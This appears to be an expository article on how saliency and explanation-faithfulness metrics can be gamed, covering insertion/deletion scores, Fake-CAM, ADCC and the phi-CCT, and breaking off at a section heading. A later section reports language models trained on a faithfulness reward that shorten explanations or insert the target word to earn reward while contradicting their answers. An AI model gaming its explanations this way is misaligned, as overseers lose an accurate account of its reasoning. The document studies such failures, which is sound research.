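# Gaming saliency evaluation metrics

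## Saliency maps and the scores used to judge them

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of a model's input, such as each pixel or region of an image or each word of a text, by how much it contributes to the model's prediction. Researchers produce these maps because nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from a neural network's millions of parameters. To evaluate a map, they usually remove or restore the parts it ranks highest and record how the model's output changes. These tests need no human judges, but a map can score well on them without accurately explaining the prediction. Raising a score this way is called gaming the metric, and it happens both accidentally and deliberately.

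In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made saliency maps for ResNet50, a standard image classifier at the time. In a photo of several sheep, the network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" had its highest scores on a black sheep, and the researchers guessed that the training data held few black sheep. In a photo of two birds, the network scored "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%, and the map for "person" lay mostly over the bird on the left. A saliency map is therefore specific to one model, one input and one class.

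For text, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I like this movie", which a sentiment classifier labels as positive. A map over its four words might put most of the weight on "like" and almost none on "this". Some methods select words without weighting them, and the selected words form a rationale, a piece of the input offered as the evidence for the prediction.

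Attribution methods, the procedures that produce these maps, fall into four main families:

- Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and use that slope as the pixel's score.
- Class activation mapping, of which Grad-CAM is a common version, takes the coarse grids of detected patterns in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by its importance to the class, and stretches the sum to the size of the image.
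- Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and record the effect on the output.
- Learned selectors are networks in their own right: one network picks out a few words or pixels, and another makes the prediction from those alone.

RISE, introduced in the 2018 paper of the same name, is a perturbation method. It applies thousands of random masks to the image (8,000 for ResNet50), runs the model on each masked copy, and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this description is exact only when a mask either fully hides or fully shows each pixel. RISE smooths its masks, so many pixels are partly visible. LIME, an older perturbation method, also runs the model on partly hidden copies, but it fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the coefficients as scores.

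### Why there is no answer key

We can check a predicted label against the true label, but to check a saliency map in the same way we would need to know which pixels the network used, which is what the map is supposed to show. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods on eight image datasets in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They note that the methods all give different explanations of the same prediction and that there are no perfect scores for deciding which is right.

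Looking at the map does not show whether it is correct either. Suppose a map for "cow" highlights the grass. The method may have failed, or the model may really recognise cows by the grass around them, in which case the map is correct and the model is flawed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in a review of 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations, whose metrics it sorts into 41 groups. Conversely, a sensible-looking map may make a flawed model seem sound.

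In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation can lose its faithfulness and remain just as plausible. If we replace the model behind a faithful and plausible explanation with one that reaches the same answer by a different process, people will find the unchanged explanation as convincing as before, but it will no longer describe the model.

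Human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell which parts of the input a model had relied on, they would not need the explanation. They raise the same objection to using regions or words that people have marked in advance as the right evidence, because people mark what a model ought to use. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. Even if the classifier answered "car" because of the road, a map that marks the road would lose points when compared with a box drawn around the car.

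Better decisions by users also don't prove that a saliency map reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model worked. The difference between a helpful explanation and an accurate one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

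Every perturbation-based metric treats a saliency map as a claim about which pixels matter most and tests that claim on the model. If the claim is right, erasing the top-ranked pixels should change the output, and erasing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not endorse, the underlying assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. This assumption fails, for instance, with redundant features, where any one of several parts is enough to keep the prediction.

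Nobody has found a way to avoid such assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of classifying it as faithful or not.

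### Insertion, deletion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard scores for images come from Petsiuk and colleagues. Both start from a ranking of the pixels by the map. For insertion, the evaluator begins with a canvas that contains no usable picture, restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and after each step records the probability that the model gives to the target class, normally the class it predicted for the full image. For deletion, the evaluator begins with the full image and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. In the form that Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, use, each score is a plain average over the n images in the sequence:

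insertion score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

deletion score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Here pₖ is the target probability at step k of insertion, as pixels are restored, and qₖ is the target probability at step k of deletion, as pixels are removed. With a good map, the probability should rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so a high insertion score and a low deletion score are better.

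Suppose an insertion test uses five images. The target class has a probability of 0.1 on the empty canvas, 0.6 with the top-ranked quarter of the pixels restored, 0.8 with half, 0.9 with three quarters, and 0.9 with the whole picture. The score is the average, 0.66. A worse map of the same picture might produce 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.36. The first and last values are the same for both maps because neither the empty canvas nor the full picture depends on the ranking, so a map can improve its score only through the values in between. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so a map that rates one pixel a hundred times higher than the next would get the same score if it rated that pixel only slightly higher.

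Petsiuk and colleagues define the score slightly differently, as the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels restored. Joining the five points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.70 instead of 0.66. The difference nearly disappears with hundreds of small steps, but with few steps it is as large as the gaps between real methods. For ResNet50 on the ImageNet photo collection, they reported average insertion scores of 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

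For text, the usual pair is sufficiency and comprehensiveness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made them standard by building them into a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Write x for the full text, r for the selected words, and p for the probability of the class that the model predicted on x:

sufficiency = p(r) − p(x)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

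If the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the selected words alone and 0.30 on the text without them, sufficiency is −0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Higher is better for both. The original benchmark reverses the subtraction for sufficiency, so lower is better there, and anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the sign.

When a saliency map gives words graded scores, someone has to decide how many words count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The first is to take as many of the top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. The second, which they use for their results, is to repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words and average the outcomes.

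One saliency method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. On ERASER's movie reviews, maps built from attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its words) agreed better with the human markings than LIME's did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored higher on both measures. Agreement with people does not guarantee a good perturbation score, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found across several kinds of model that even human markings do not necessarily do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

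### Fills and damaged inputs

All four formulas involve removing part of the image, but an image classifier needs a value at every pixel. The evaluator therefore has to replace the removed pixels with other values, called the fill (also baseline or reference). Common choices are black, the dataset's average colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or content from a generative model.

None of these fills is neutral. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the average colour hardly alters a pixel that was already close to it, that noise and flat patches add sharp detail that ordinary photos lack, and that blur may leave much of the information in place. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has fewer hard edges,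 and report that this gave higher scores for all methods. For deletion they went back to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so its confidence would barely drop. The insertion and deletion scores, which people quote side by side, have thus used different fills from the start. The comparison between methods within one paper is still fair, because they all get the same treatment, but absolute scores are hard to compare across papers.

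A more general problem is that a photo with half its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, and a model's output on such inputs can be more or less arbitrary. Say the evaluator covers a patch of background and confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The patch may have held evidence for the class, or it may have held none and the model simply performs poorly on pictures with a strange patch in them. The score records only the total fall, so it cannot separate the two causes. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) shows a case where an earlier method replaced part of a background with random values from a bell-shaped distribution. The background did not matter, but the prediction dropped because the image had become abnormal. Damage can also raise confidence, as with the balloon.

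The shift away from normal images can change how maps rank because it does not affect them all equally. A map with scattered high scores leaves a speckled image, while a map with one compact blob leaves a neat hole. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that this shift often puts poor maps above better ones, depending on how much of the image the evaluator has altered.

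Researchers have tried several ways to limit the effect of deletion artefacts. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion once 15% of the pixels are gone, while the image still resembles a photo. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) blacks out the least important pixels instead, on the view that a good map should find the ones whose loss changes the output little. The paper argues that this partly separates the effect of artefacts from the effect of removing important pixels. A simple control is to delete parts of the input at random. In the ERASER movie reviews, random word scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, against 0.187 for LIME, so a good part of LIME's score does depend on which words it chose. The control is rough because random words are sometimes evidence too, and because deleting them damages the text differently.

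The most thorough attempt is remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018. The evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new model on the damaged images, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the fill appears thousands of times in training, it should no longer confuse the new model. The 2019 full-gradient paper also uses this test, on CIFAR-100 images. Gevaert and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark, and their objection seems right. A retrained network can rely on parts of the picture that the original ignored, so its accuracy is evidence about what the data contain, not about what the original model used. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a cow-shaped patch of flat colour is still recognisable as a cow.

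Insertion and deletion scores depend on the particular series of altered images used to compute them. Zhang and McMillan explain that, besides the map, this series depends on the fill, how it is blended in, and the size of the steps. A high insertion score means that the restored pixels were enough to raise the target probability along that series. It does not establish that the model reached the class through the same internal process as on the unaltered image.

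### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering task in which each system must also name the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by overlap with human-marked answers and sentences. The researchers had crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems for qualities such as usefulness and consistency, then compared the ratings with the leaderboard scores in a moving 12-month window. The correlation between ratings and scores fell over time from moderately positive to low, and in places negative.

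This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because with only ten systems there are few in any one window, each system had only five raters, and the study assumes faithfulness and measures what users perceive. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) applies the law to faithfulness scores themselves, raising sufficiency and comprehensiveness by changing how the model behaves on shortened texts.

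Gaming here means raising a score in a way that does not make the explanation more faithful, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. A researcher who tries six fills and in good faith keeps the one under which a new method wins has gamed the metric. But a surprisingly high score does not prove gaming. Zhang and McMillan point out that a map may mark only a small part of an object and still be faithful, if the model really used that part. Distinguishing a gamed score from a faithful map requires evidence from outside the score.

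A person can change four things to get a better score. One is the map itself, with the method and the model left alone. For example, average drop measures how much confidence falls when the model sees only the marked region, so if a map marks nearly the whole picture, confidence barely falls. Another is the method. Its designer can make it search for whichever pixels raise the score, or can train a selector whose choice of words reveals the label, regardless of what the words mean.

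The model's owner can also change how it responds to inputs with missing parts, which every formula above depends on, without changing how it behaves on whole inputs. Finally, the evaluator can change the evaluation by choosing the fill, the step size, the share of pixels to remove and the sign convention. In the five-image example, joining the points with lines instead of averaging them raised the score from 0.66 to 0.70 without any change to the map.

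## Trivial explanations that score almost perfectly

The simplest way to improve a score is to change only the map. This works on two related scores for images, average drop and increase in confidence.

### Average drop and increase in confidence

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) proposed a variant of Grad-CAM and two scores for comparing it with the original. To compute the scores, the evaluator multiplies each pixel of the image by its value in the saliency map, which normally runs from 0 to 1. A pixel stays unchanged where the map is 1, keeps half its brightness where the map is 0.5, and turns black where the map is 0. The model then classifies this masked image.

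Write Y for the model's confidence in the predicted class on the full image, and O for its confidence in the same class on the masked image. For one image:

drop = max(0, Y − O) / Y × 100%

The average drop is the mean of this value over all test images, and lower is better. In the paper's example, confidence falls from 0.8 on the full image to 0.4 on the masked one, a 50% drop. If confidence rises, the formula counts the drop as zero. The other score, increase in confidence (also called average increase), is the percentage of images on which O is higher than Y, and higher is better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected such rises when a distracting background had lowered the model's confidence on the full image.

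On the ImageNet validation photos with VGG-16, an older image classifier, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop in confidence of 36.84%, against 46.56% for Grad-CAM. It raised confidence on 17.05% of the images, against 13.42%. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ fits the model better. But they had also designed it to cover whole objects where Grad-CAM often marked only parts. A map that keeps more of the picture usually lowers the model's confidence less, so neither score can distinguish a better-chosen region from a larger one.

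### Fake-CAM

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploit this weakness with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it is 0. The map is the same for every image, class and network, so it contains no information about any prediction.

Fake-CAM's masked image is the original with one of its 50,176 pixels missing. The model's confidence hardly changes, so the average drop is almost zero. Fake-CAM probably does well on increase in confidence because removing one pixel should raise the confidence slightly on some images and lower it slightly on others, and the metric counts every rise equally, however small. Fake-CAM therefore gets credit on nearly half of the images. A real map hides much more of the image, which usually lowers confidence.

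Poppi and colleagues ran Fake-CAM beside real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. The results for two of the networks, in per cent, include those for Score-CAM, which weights each of the network's grids by the model's confidence when that grid masks the image.

| Method | Average drop, VGG-16 | Average drop, ResNet-50 | Increase in confidence, VGG-16 | Increase in confidence, ResNet-50 |
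|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 32.99 | 5.92 | 24.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 12.82 | 20.10 | 40.63 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 8.61 | 24.75 | 46.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.38 | 45.51 | 47.54 |

Poppi and colleagues call both of Fake-CAM's scores almost ideal and say that it beats the real methods on both scores with every network. Their figures support this for the average drop, which stays below 0.4% on every network. But the increase in confidence ranges from 42% to 48%, far from the ideal of 100%, and Score-CAM does better on two of the networks, with 47.93% against 43.98% on ResNet-101 and 47.70% against 42.43% on ResNeXt-101. The criticism of the metric still holds, because a map with no content should not come close to the best real method.

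These scores are also hard to compare across papers. Grad-CAM's average drop with VGG-16 was 46.56% in the 2017 paper and 66.42% here, although both teams used the ImageNet validation set.

Insertion and deletion give Fake-CAM poor scores more often, because they use only the order of the pixels and nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels tie. On ResNet-50, its deletion score was 38.06%, far worse than Grad-CAM's 17.49%. But on VGG-16, its insertion score was 35.70%, much better than Grad-CAM's 19.56%.

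Sufficiency, the text score, has the same weakness as average drop. An explanation that selects every word has a sufficiency of exactly 0, meaning the model loses no confidence. The ERASER benchmark avoids this by fixing the share of words each method may select.

### ADCC and what it penalises

To stop maps like Fake-CAM from winning, Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other quantities:

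- Complexity is the sum of the map's values. To express it as a percentage, we divide by the number of pixels, so a map that is 1 everywhere has a complexity of 100%.
- Coherency measures whether the method produces the same map again when it runs on the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled so that a perfect match is 100% and no correlation is 50%.

The combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, is a harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

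ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number in it. With VGG-16, Fake-CAM has a coherency of 1, because its map never changes, and an average drop of 0.0015. Its complexity is 50,175/50,176, so the middle term of the sum is 50,176 and the other two are about 1 each. ADCC is then 3/50,178, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% that Poppi and colleagues report. An ordinary average of the same three numbers would be 67%. The real methods in the table above scored between 53.52% and 81.66%.

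ADCC thus penalises a map for marking too much but not for marking too little. Suppose a photo shows two dogs and the network would recognise either one alone. To use invented numbers, a map that marks both dogs might have a complexity of 40%, a coherency of 95% and a drop of 5%, which gives an ADCC of 80%. A map that marks only one dog's face might have a complexity of 5%, the same coherency and a drop of 10%, which gives 93%. The second map leaves out most of the evidence but scores higher than any real method in the 2021 experiments. Networks often stay confident when shown only a small part of an image, and ADCC then favours the smaller map.

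Poppi and colleagues define the ideal map as the minimum set of pixels that explains the output, so they could reply that this is the right result. That goal is reasonable for finding out what would be enough for the prediction, but wrong for finding out everything the network used, for instance to check whether it also relies on a hospital's watermark.

Researchers still use ADCC. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) includes it among six metrics for testing ShapleyCAM, a class activation method based on a game-theoretic rule for dividing credit fairly among players. Three of the other five metrics are components of ADCC. The paper also has a useful control that combines the network's grids with random weights. On four ResNet models, the random weights had ADCC scores between 45% and 51%, Grad-CAM scored between 77% and 79%, and ShapleyCAM scored about 0.1 points higher than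 Grad-CAM.

The random control did so well partly because uncorrelated maps still score 50% for coherency, so the useful range of the score is much narrower than 0 to 100%. ShapleyCAM's gain over Grad-CAM is also hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, ADCC rose from 78.64% to 78.77%, while the average drop was practically unchanged (13.84% and 13.85%). Cai reports the components of ADCC separately, and they show that the whole gain came from slightly smaller and more stable maps. That is weak evidence that ShapleyCAM's maps describe the network better.

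### A formal definition of gameability

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of failure. The paper studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers. The evaluator tests an explanation by inserting a word into the question and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the word mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

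In one example, Siegel and colleagues give Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the premise that a teacher is warning her students to be quiet in a museum, and ask it to judge the statement that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. It answers "neutral". Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changes the answer to "contradiction", and the explanation mentions the new word. In another example, inserting "greyish" before "building" changes the answer from "neutral" to "entailment", but the explanation does not mention "greyish", so Siegel and colleagues count it as unfaithful.

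The Counterfactual Test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts words into a question and counts only the insertions that change the model's answer. Its score, expressed so that higher is better, is the share of those insertions that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the question includes the inserted word.

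The formal definition uses I for the impact of an inserted word on the model's prediction and E for whether the explanation mentions the word. A metric is α-gameable if, given unlimited test data, some model reaches an expected score of at least α even though E and I are statistically independent. Independence means that knowing whether the explanation mentions a word doesn't help predict whether the word mattered.

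Siegel and colleagues prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, meaning a model can reach the maximum score without conveying any information. They consider a model that picks its answers at random and repeats the input as its explanation. Its explanations mention every inserted word, so E is constant and therefore independent of any other variable, which gives a score of 1.

The same idea applies to image metrics, although the definition was written for text. Fake-CAM ignores what the network does, yet it reaches an average drop of 0.15%. ADCC prevents Fake-CAM from scoring well, but not every uninformative map. Suppose a map always marks the same central fifth of the picture. Its coherency is 100% and its complexity is 20%. If the model lost 40% of its confidence on average, which is possible because photographers tend to centre their subject, the map's ADCC would be 77%, slightly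 above the 75.27% that Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-50 in the 2021 experiments.

### A score based on correlation

To give uninformative explanations no credit, the evaluator must also check insertions that did not change the answer. Siegel and colleagues propose the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether the explanation mentions an insertion and whether that insertion changed the answer.

Suppose an evaluator inserts 100 words and 20 of them change the answer. The explanations mention 15 of those 20, and also 10 of the 80 words that made no difference. The Counterfactual Test gives 15/20, or 0.75. The phi-CCT is

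(15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 0.58

where 70 is the number of harmless words that the explanations left out and 5 is the number of important words they missed. An explainer that mentions half of the words at random would score 0.5 on the Counterfactual Test but 0 on the phi-CCT. For an explainer that mentions every word, the formula becomes 0/0, because there is no variation to correlate, and the evaluator has to set the score to zero by convention.

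Siegel and colleagues prove that the phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable. The same holds for an older version, the CCT, which uses the size of the shift in the model's probabilities instead of a yes or no. In tests on 75 language models, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%. The phi-CCT therefore loses little information, and evaluators can use it on commercial models whose probabilities they can't see.

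One weakness of correlation is that it depends on how often the insertions change the answer. On ComVE, a dataset about common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. If we keep the rates from the example above (mentions for 75% of the important words and 12.5% of the harmless ones) but make only 1.4% of the words important, the phi-CCT falls from 0.58 to 0.22. Nearly all the words are then harmless, so the score is low mainly because of needless mentions. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less, and Qwen did score higher when the researchers asked it for concise explanations.

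To reduce this effect, they also propose F-AUROC, which compares the two mention rates across explanations of five requested lengths. It runs from 0.5, the score for an uninformative explainer, to 1. Larger models tended to be more faithful by this and every other measure in the study. The researchers warn that these were ordinary common-sense questions, where the explanation people find most natural may also be the true one.

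These proofs rule out only explanations that contain no information about impact. Siegel and colleagues point out that the evaluator inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model could learn to generate explanations that include only those, or that list words without explaining anything. People can also change the model instead of the explanations, so that even random explanations score well.

### Training language models on the score

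Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the phi-CCT into a training target, so Goodhart's law applies. A correlation needs a whole dataset, so they used a simpler reward for each example. An explanation scores 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half of their training examples, so a model that always or never mentions it averages 0.5.

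The experiments used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training favoured those whose reward was above the average for the 16. Some models were trained on questions with random words inserted, and others on questions with an added opinion that suggested a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The phi-CCT scores below are for new questions from the two training datasets and for two datasets not used in training.

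| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training clearly raised scores on familiar datasets. Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but their figures support this only for opinions. For random words, scores on new datasets stayed near zero (margin of error about 0.07). Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training on opinions, but only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words. The paper's text describes this result the other way round.

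In a separate experiment, the models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen's answers on random words became much more accurate, with the correlation rising from 0.239 to 0.552. But the models' explanations still did not mention the influential words, so a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

Cheah and colleagues monitored two shortcuts. A model might write shorter explanations, so that it has fewer chances to mention a harmless word, or copy large parts of the question, so that the inserted word is bound to appear. They measured the length of each explanation and the share of its words that came from the question. Copying did not rise noticeably in the explanations that correctly mentioned the insertion, but explanations did get shorter, especially those that left the insertion out. They conclude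 that training avoided reward hacking, even though shortening was one of the two hacks they were looking for. They concede that shortening may remove context that a human overseer needs.

Part of the improvement may also come from changed answers instead of better explanations. The researchers tested which insertions mattered only once, on the model before training. During training, the model's answers may have shifted towards those labels, which would raise the final score even if its explanations were no more accurate. The researchers did not measure this shift, or whether the models got worse at answering the questions.

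The published examples show another gap in the program that checks for mentions, which looks only for forms of the inserted word. In one example, where the inserted word was "smilingly", the untrained Qwen model wrote that the statement "introduces the idea of smiling", and the program recorded no mention. After training on opinions, the model used the word "smilingly" in a very similar explanation and earned the reward.

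In another example, a model has to say what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options changed the model's answer to "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". After training on random words, one model explained this answer by writing that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation contradicts the answer but earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

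## Small regions and redundant evidence

ADCC can score a map of one dog's face higher than a map of both dogs in the picture. The preference for small maps is older than ADCC and has a reasonable basis. If a small part of an image is enough for the prediction, marking only that part is more informative than marking everything. This preference becomes a problem when the image contains the same evidence more than once.

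### The smallest sufficient region

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions that a saliency map could mark: the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In their photo of several seals, the sufficient region is a tiny patch showing part of one seal's face with its whiskers. Even a person would find it hard to recognise, but the classifier is over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include the evidence of every seal.

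Dabkowski and Gal wanted maps that do well on both definitions, but their metric tests only the first. The evaluator draws the tightest rectangle around everything the map marks, crops the image to that rectangle, and runs the classifier on the crop. Write a for the crop's share of the image area and p for the probability of the class on the crop:

score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. The floor of 0.05 counts any crop smaller than 5% of the image as 5%, which keeps the score stable for very small crops.

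With natural logarithms, a 10% crop with a probability of 0.9 scores −2.30 + 0.11 = −2.20. A 50% crop with a probability of 0.99 scores −0.69 + 0.01 = −0.68, which is much worse. Fake-CAM, which marks every pixel but one, would get a crop of the whole picture and a score of about 0, so this metric penalizes maps that mark too much. But it favors small crops so strongly that they can score well even when the classifier's confidence is low. Halving the crop offsets halving the probability, and a 5% crop with a probability of only 0.1 narrowly beats the 50% crop at 0.99.

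The metric uses a crop instead of a mask because filling in the masked area can add evidence, as with the oval that looked like a balloon. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photo of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Cropping avoids such artificial patterns, but the evaluator has to stretch each crop to the classifier's input size, which distorts the object.

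Because the score depends on the rectangular crop, a map that marks only two pixels, at opposite corners of a dog's face, scores the same as a map of the whole face. Suppose two dogs stand in opposite corners of a photo. A map of one dog might need a 10% crop and score −2.20, while a map of both might need a 90% crop and score −0.10 at a probability of 0.99. The second map scores worse because its rectangle must include all the background between the dogs.

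Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, object that the metric scores a map of an entire dog worse than a map of its face, because the face is enough for the classification. They propose measuring the share of the map's total score that falls inside a box drawn around the object. This doesn't solve the problem, because a map of the face lies entirely inside the box and gets the maximum of 1, just like a map of the whole dog. Drawing the box also reintroduces the human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

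Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argue in *XRAI* that the smallest sufficient region misses areas that are less important but still useful, or problematic. Their method ranks all regions of the image instead of stopping at the first sufficient one. In a photo of two goldfinches, it marks one bird when limited to 3% of the area and both when limited to 10%, which makes the larger map better for anyone interested in the second bird. However, their metrics are similar to insertion: they start from a blurred image, sharpen the highest-ranked regions first, and track the model's performance. If the first bird is enough for a confident "goldfinch" prediction, sharpening the second can add almost nothing to the score.

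### An example with four tiles

Suppose an image has four tiles. Tiles A and B each show a dog, and C and D show only background. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when A or B is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. A and B are redundant because either one is enough to produce the higher probability. One saliency map ranks the tiles A, B, C, D. Another ranks them A, C, D, B, placing the second dog below the background.

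Insertion starts from an empty canvas, where the probability is 0.1, and both orders restore A first. This raises the probability to 0.9, where it stays, so both maps score (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.74. Their deletion scores differ. With the order A, B, C, D, removing A leaves the probability at 0.9 because the dog in B is still visible. Removing B then lowers it to 0.1, for a score of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.42. With the order A, C, D, B, the dog in B stays visible until the last step, and the score is 0.74. Lower is better for deletion, so only deletion penalises the map that ranked B last.

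If the model instead needs both dogs, its probability is 0.9 only when A and B are both visible. Removing A alone then makes the prediction fail, so the deletion score is 0.26 for both orders. The insertion score is 0.58 for the order that restores B second and 0.26 for the order that restores it last.

| What the model needs | Order of tiles | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, B, C, D | 0.74 | 0.42 |
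| A or B | A, C, D, B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A and B | A, B, C, D | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| A and B | A, C, D, B | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Neither score is right in general, because insertion doesn't detect omitted evidence when the parts are alternatives, and deletion doesn't detect it when they work together. Insertion minus deletion detects the omission in both cases (0.32 for the first order and 0 for the second), but this is partly luck because the example is so simple.

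The text scores behave the same way. If either dog is enough and a map selects only tile A, sufficiency is 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0 because B remains in the input. Selecting both dogs leaves sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 0.8. Redundancy also affects the maps that methods produce. A method that hides one tile at a time would measure no change for any of the four, so it would rate both dogs as no more important than the background.

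*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an even smaller model. Its output is the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and it ignores a third, x₃. All three are set to 1. One map ranks x₃ first, then x₂, then x₁. Another ranks x₁ first, then x₃, then x₂. Insertion gives the two maps different scores, but deletion gives them the same score, even though the second map is right to rank x₁ above x₃. They tie under deletion because in both cases the output stays at 1 until the last input is removed.

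They conclude that an evaluator should test necessity and sufficiency separately. A feature is necessary if the prediction fails without it and sufficient if the prediction holds with it alone. Here neither x₁ nor x₂ is necessary, but each is sufficient. In their tests of common attribution methods on image classifiers, some methods did better on necessity and others on sufficiency, and none was always best on both.

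Even a map that passes both tests can omit evidence. Wang and colleagues give the logical statement "(A and B) or (C and D)", in which no single condition is necessary or sufficient. Suppose a classifier works this way, where A and B are the ears and muzzle of one dog, and C and D are those of another. A map that marks A, B and C is sufficient, because it contains a complete pair. It is also destroying, because removing those three features leaves only D. But the map omits D, which is as useful to the model as the other three.

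### SEAMS and images with several objects

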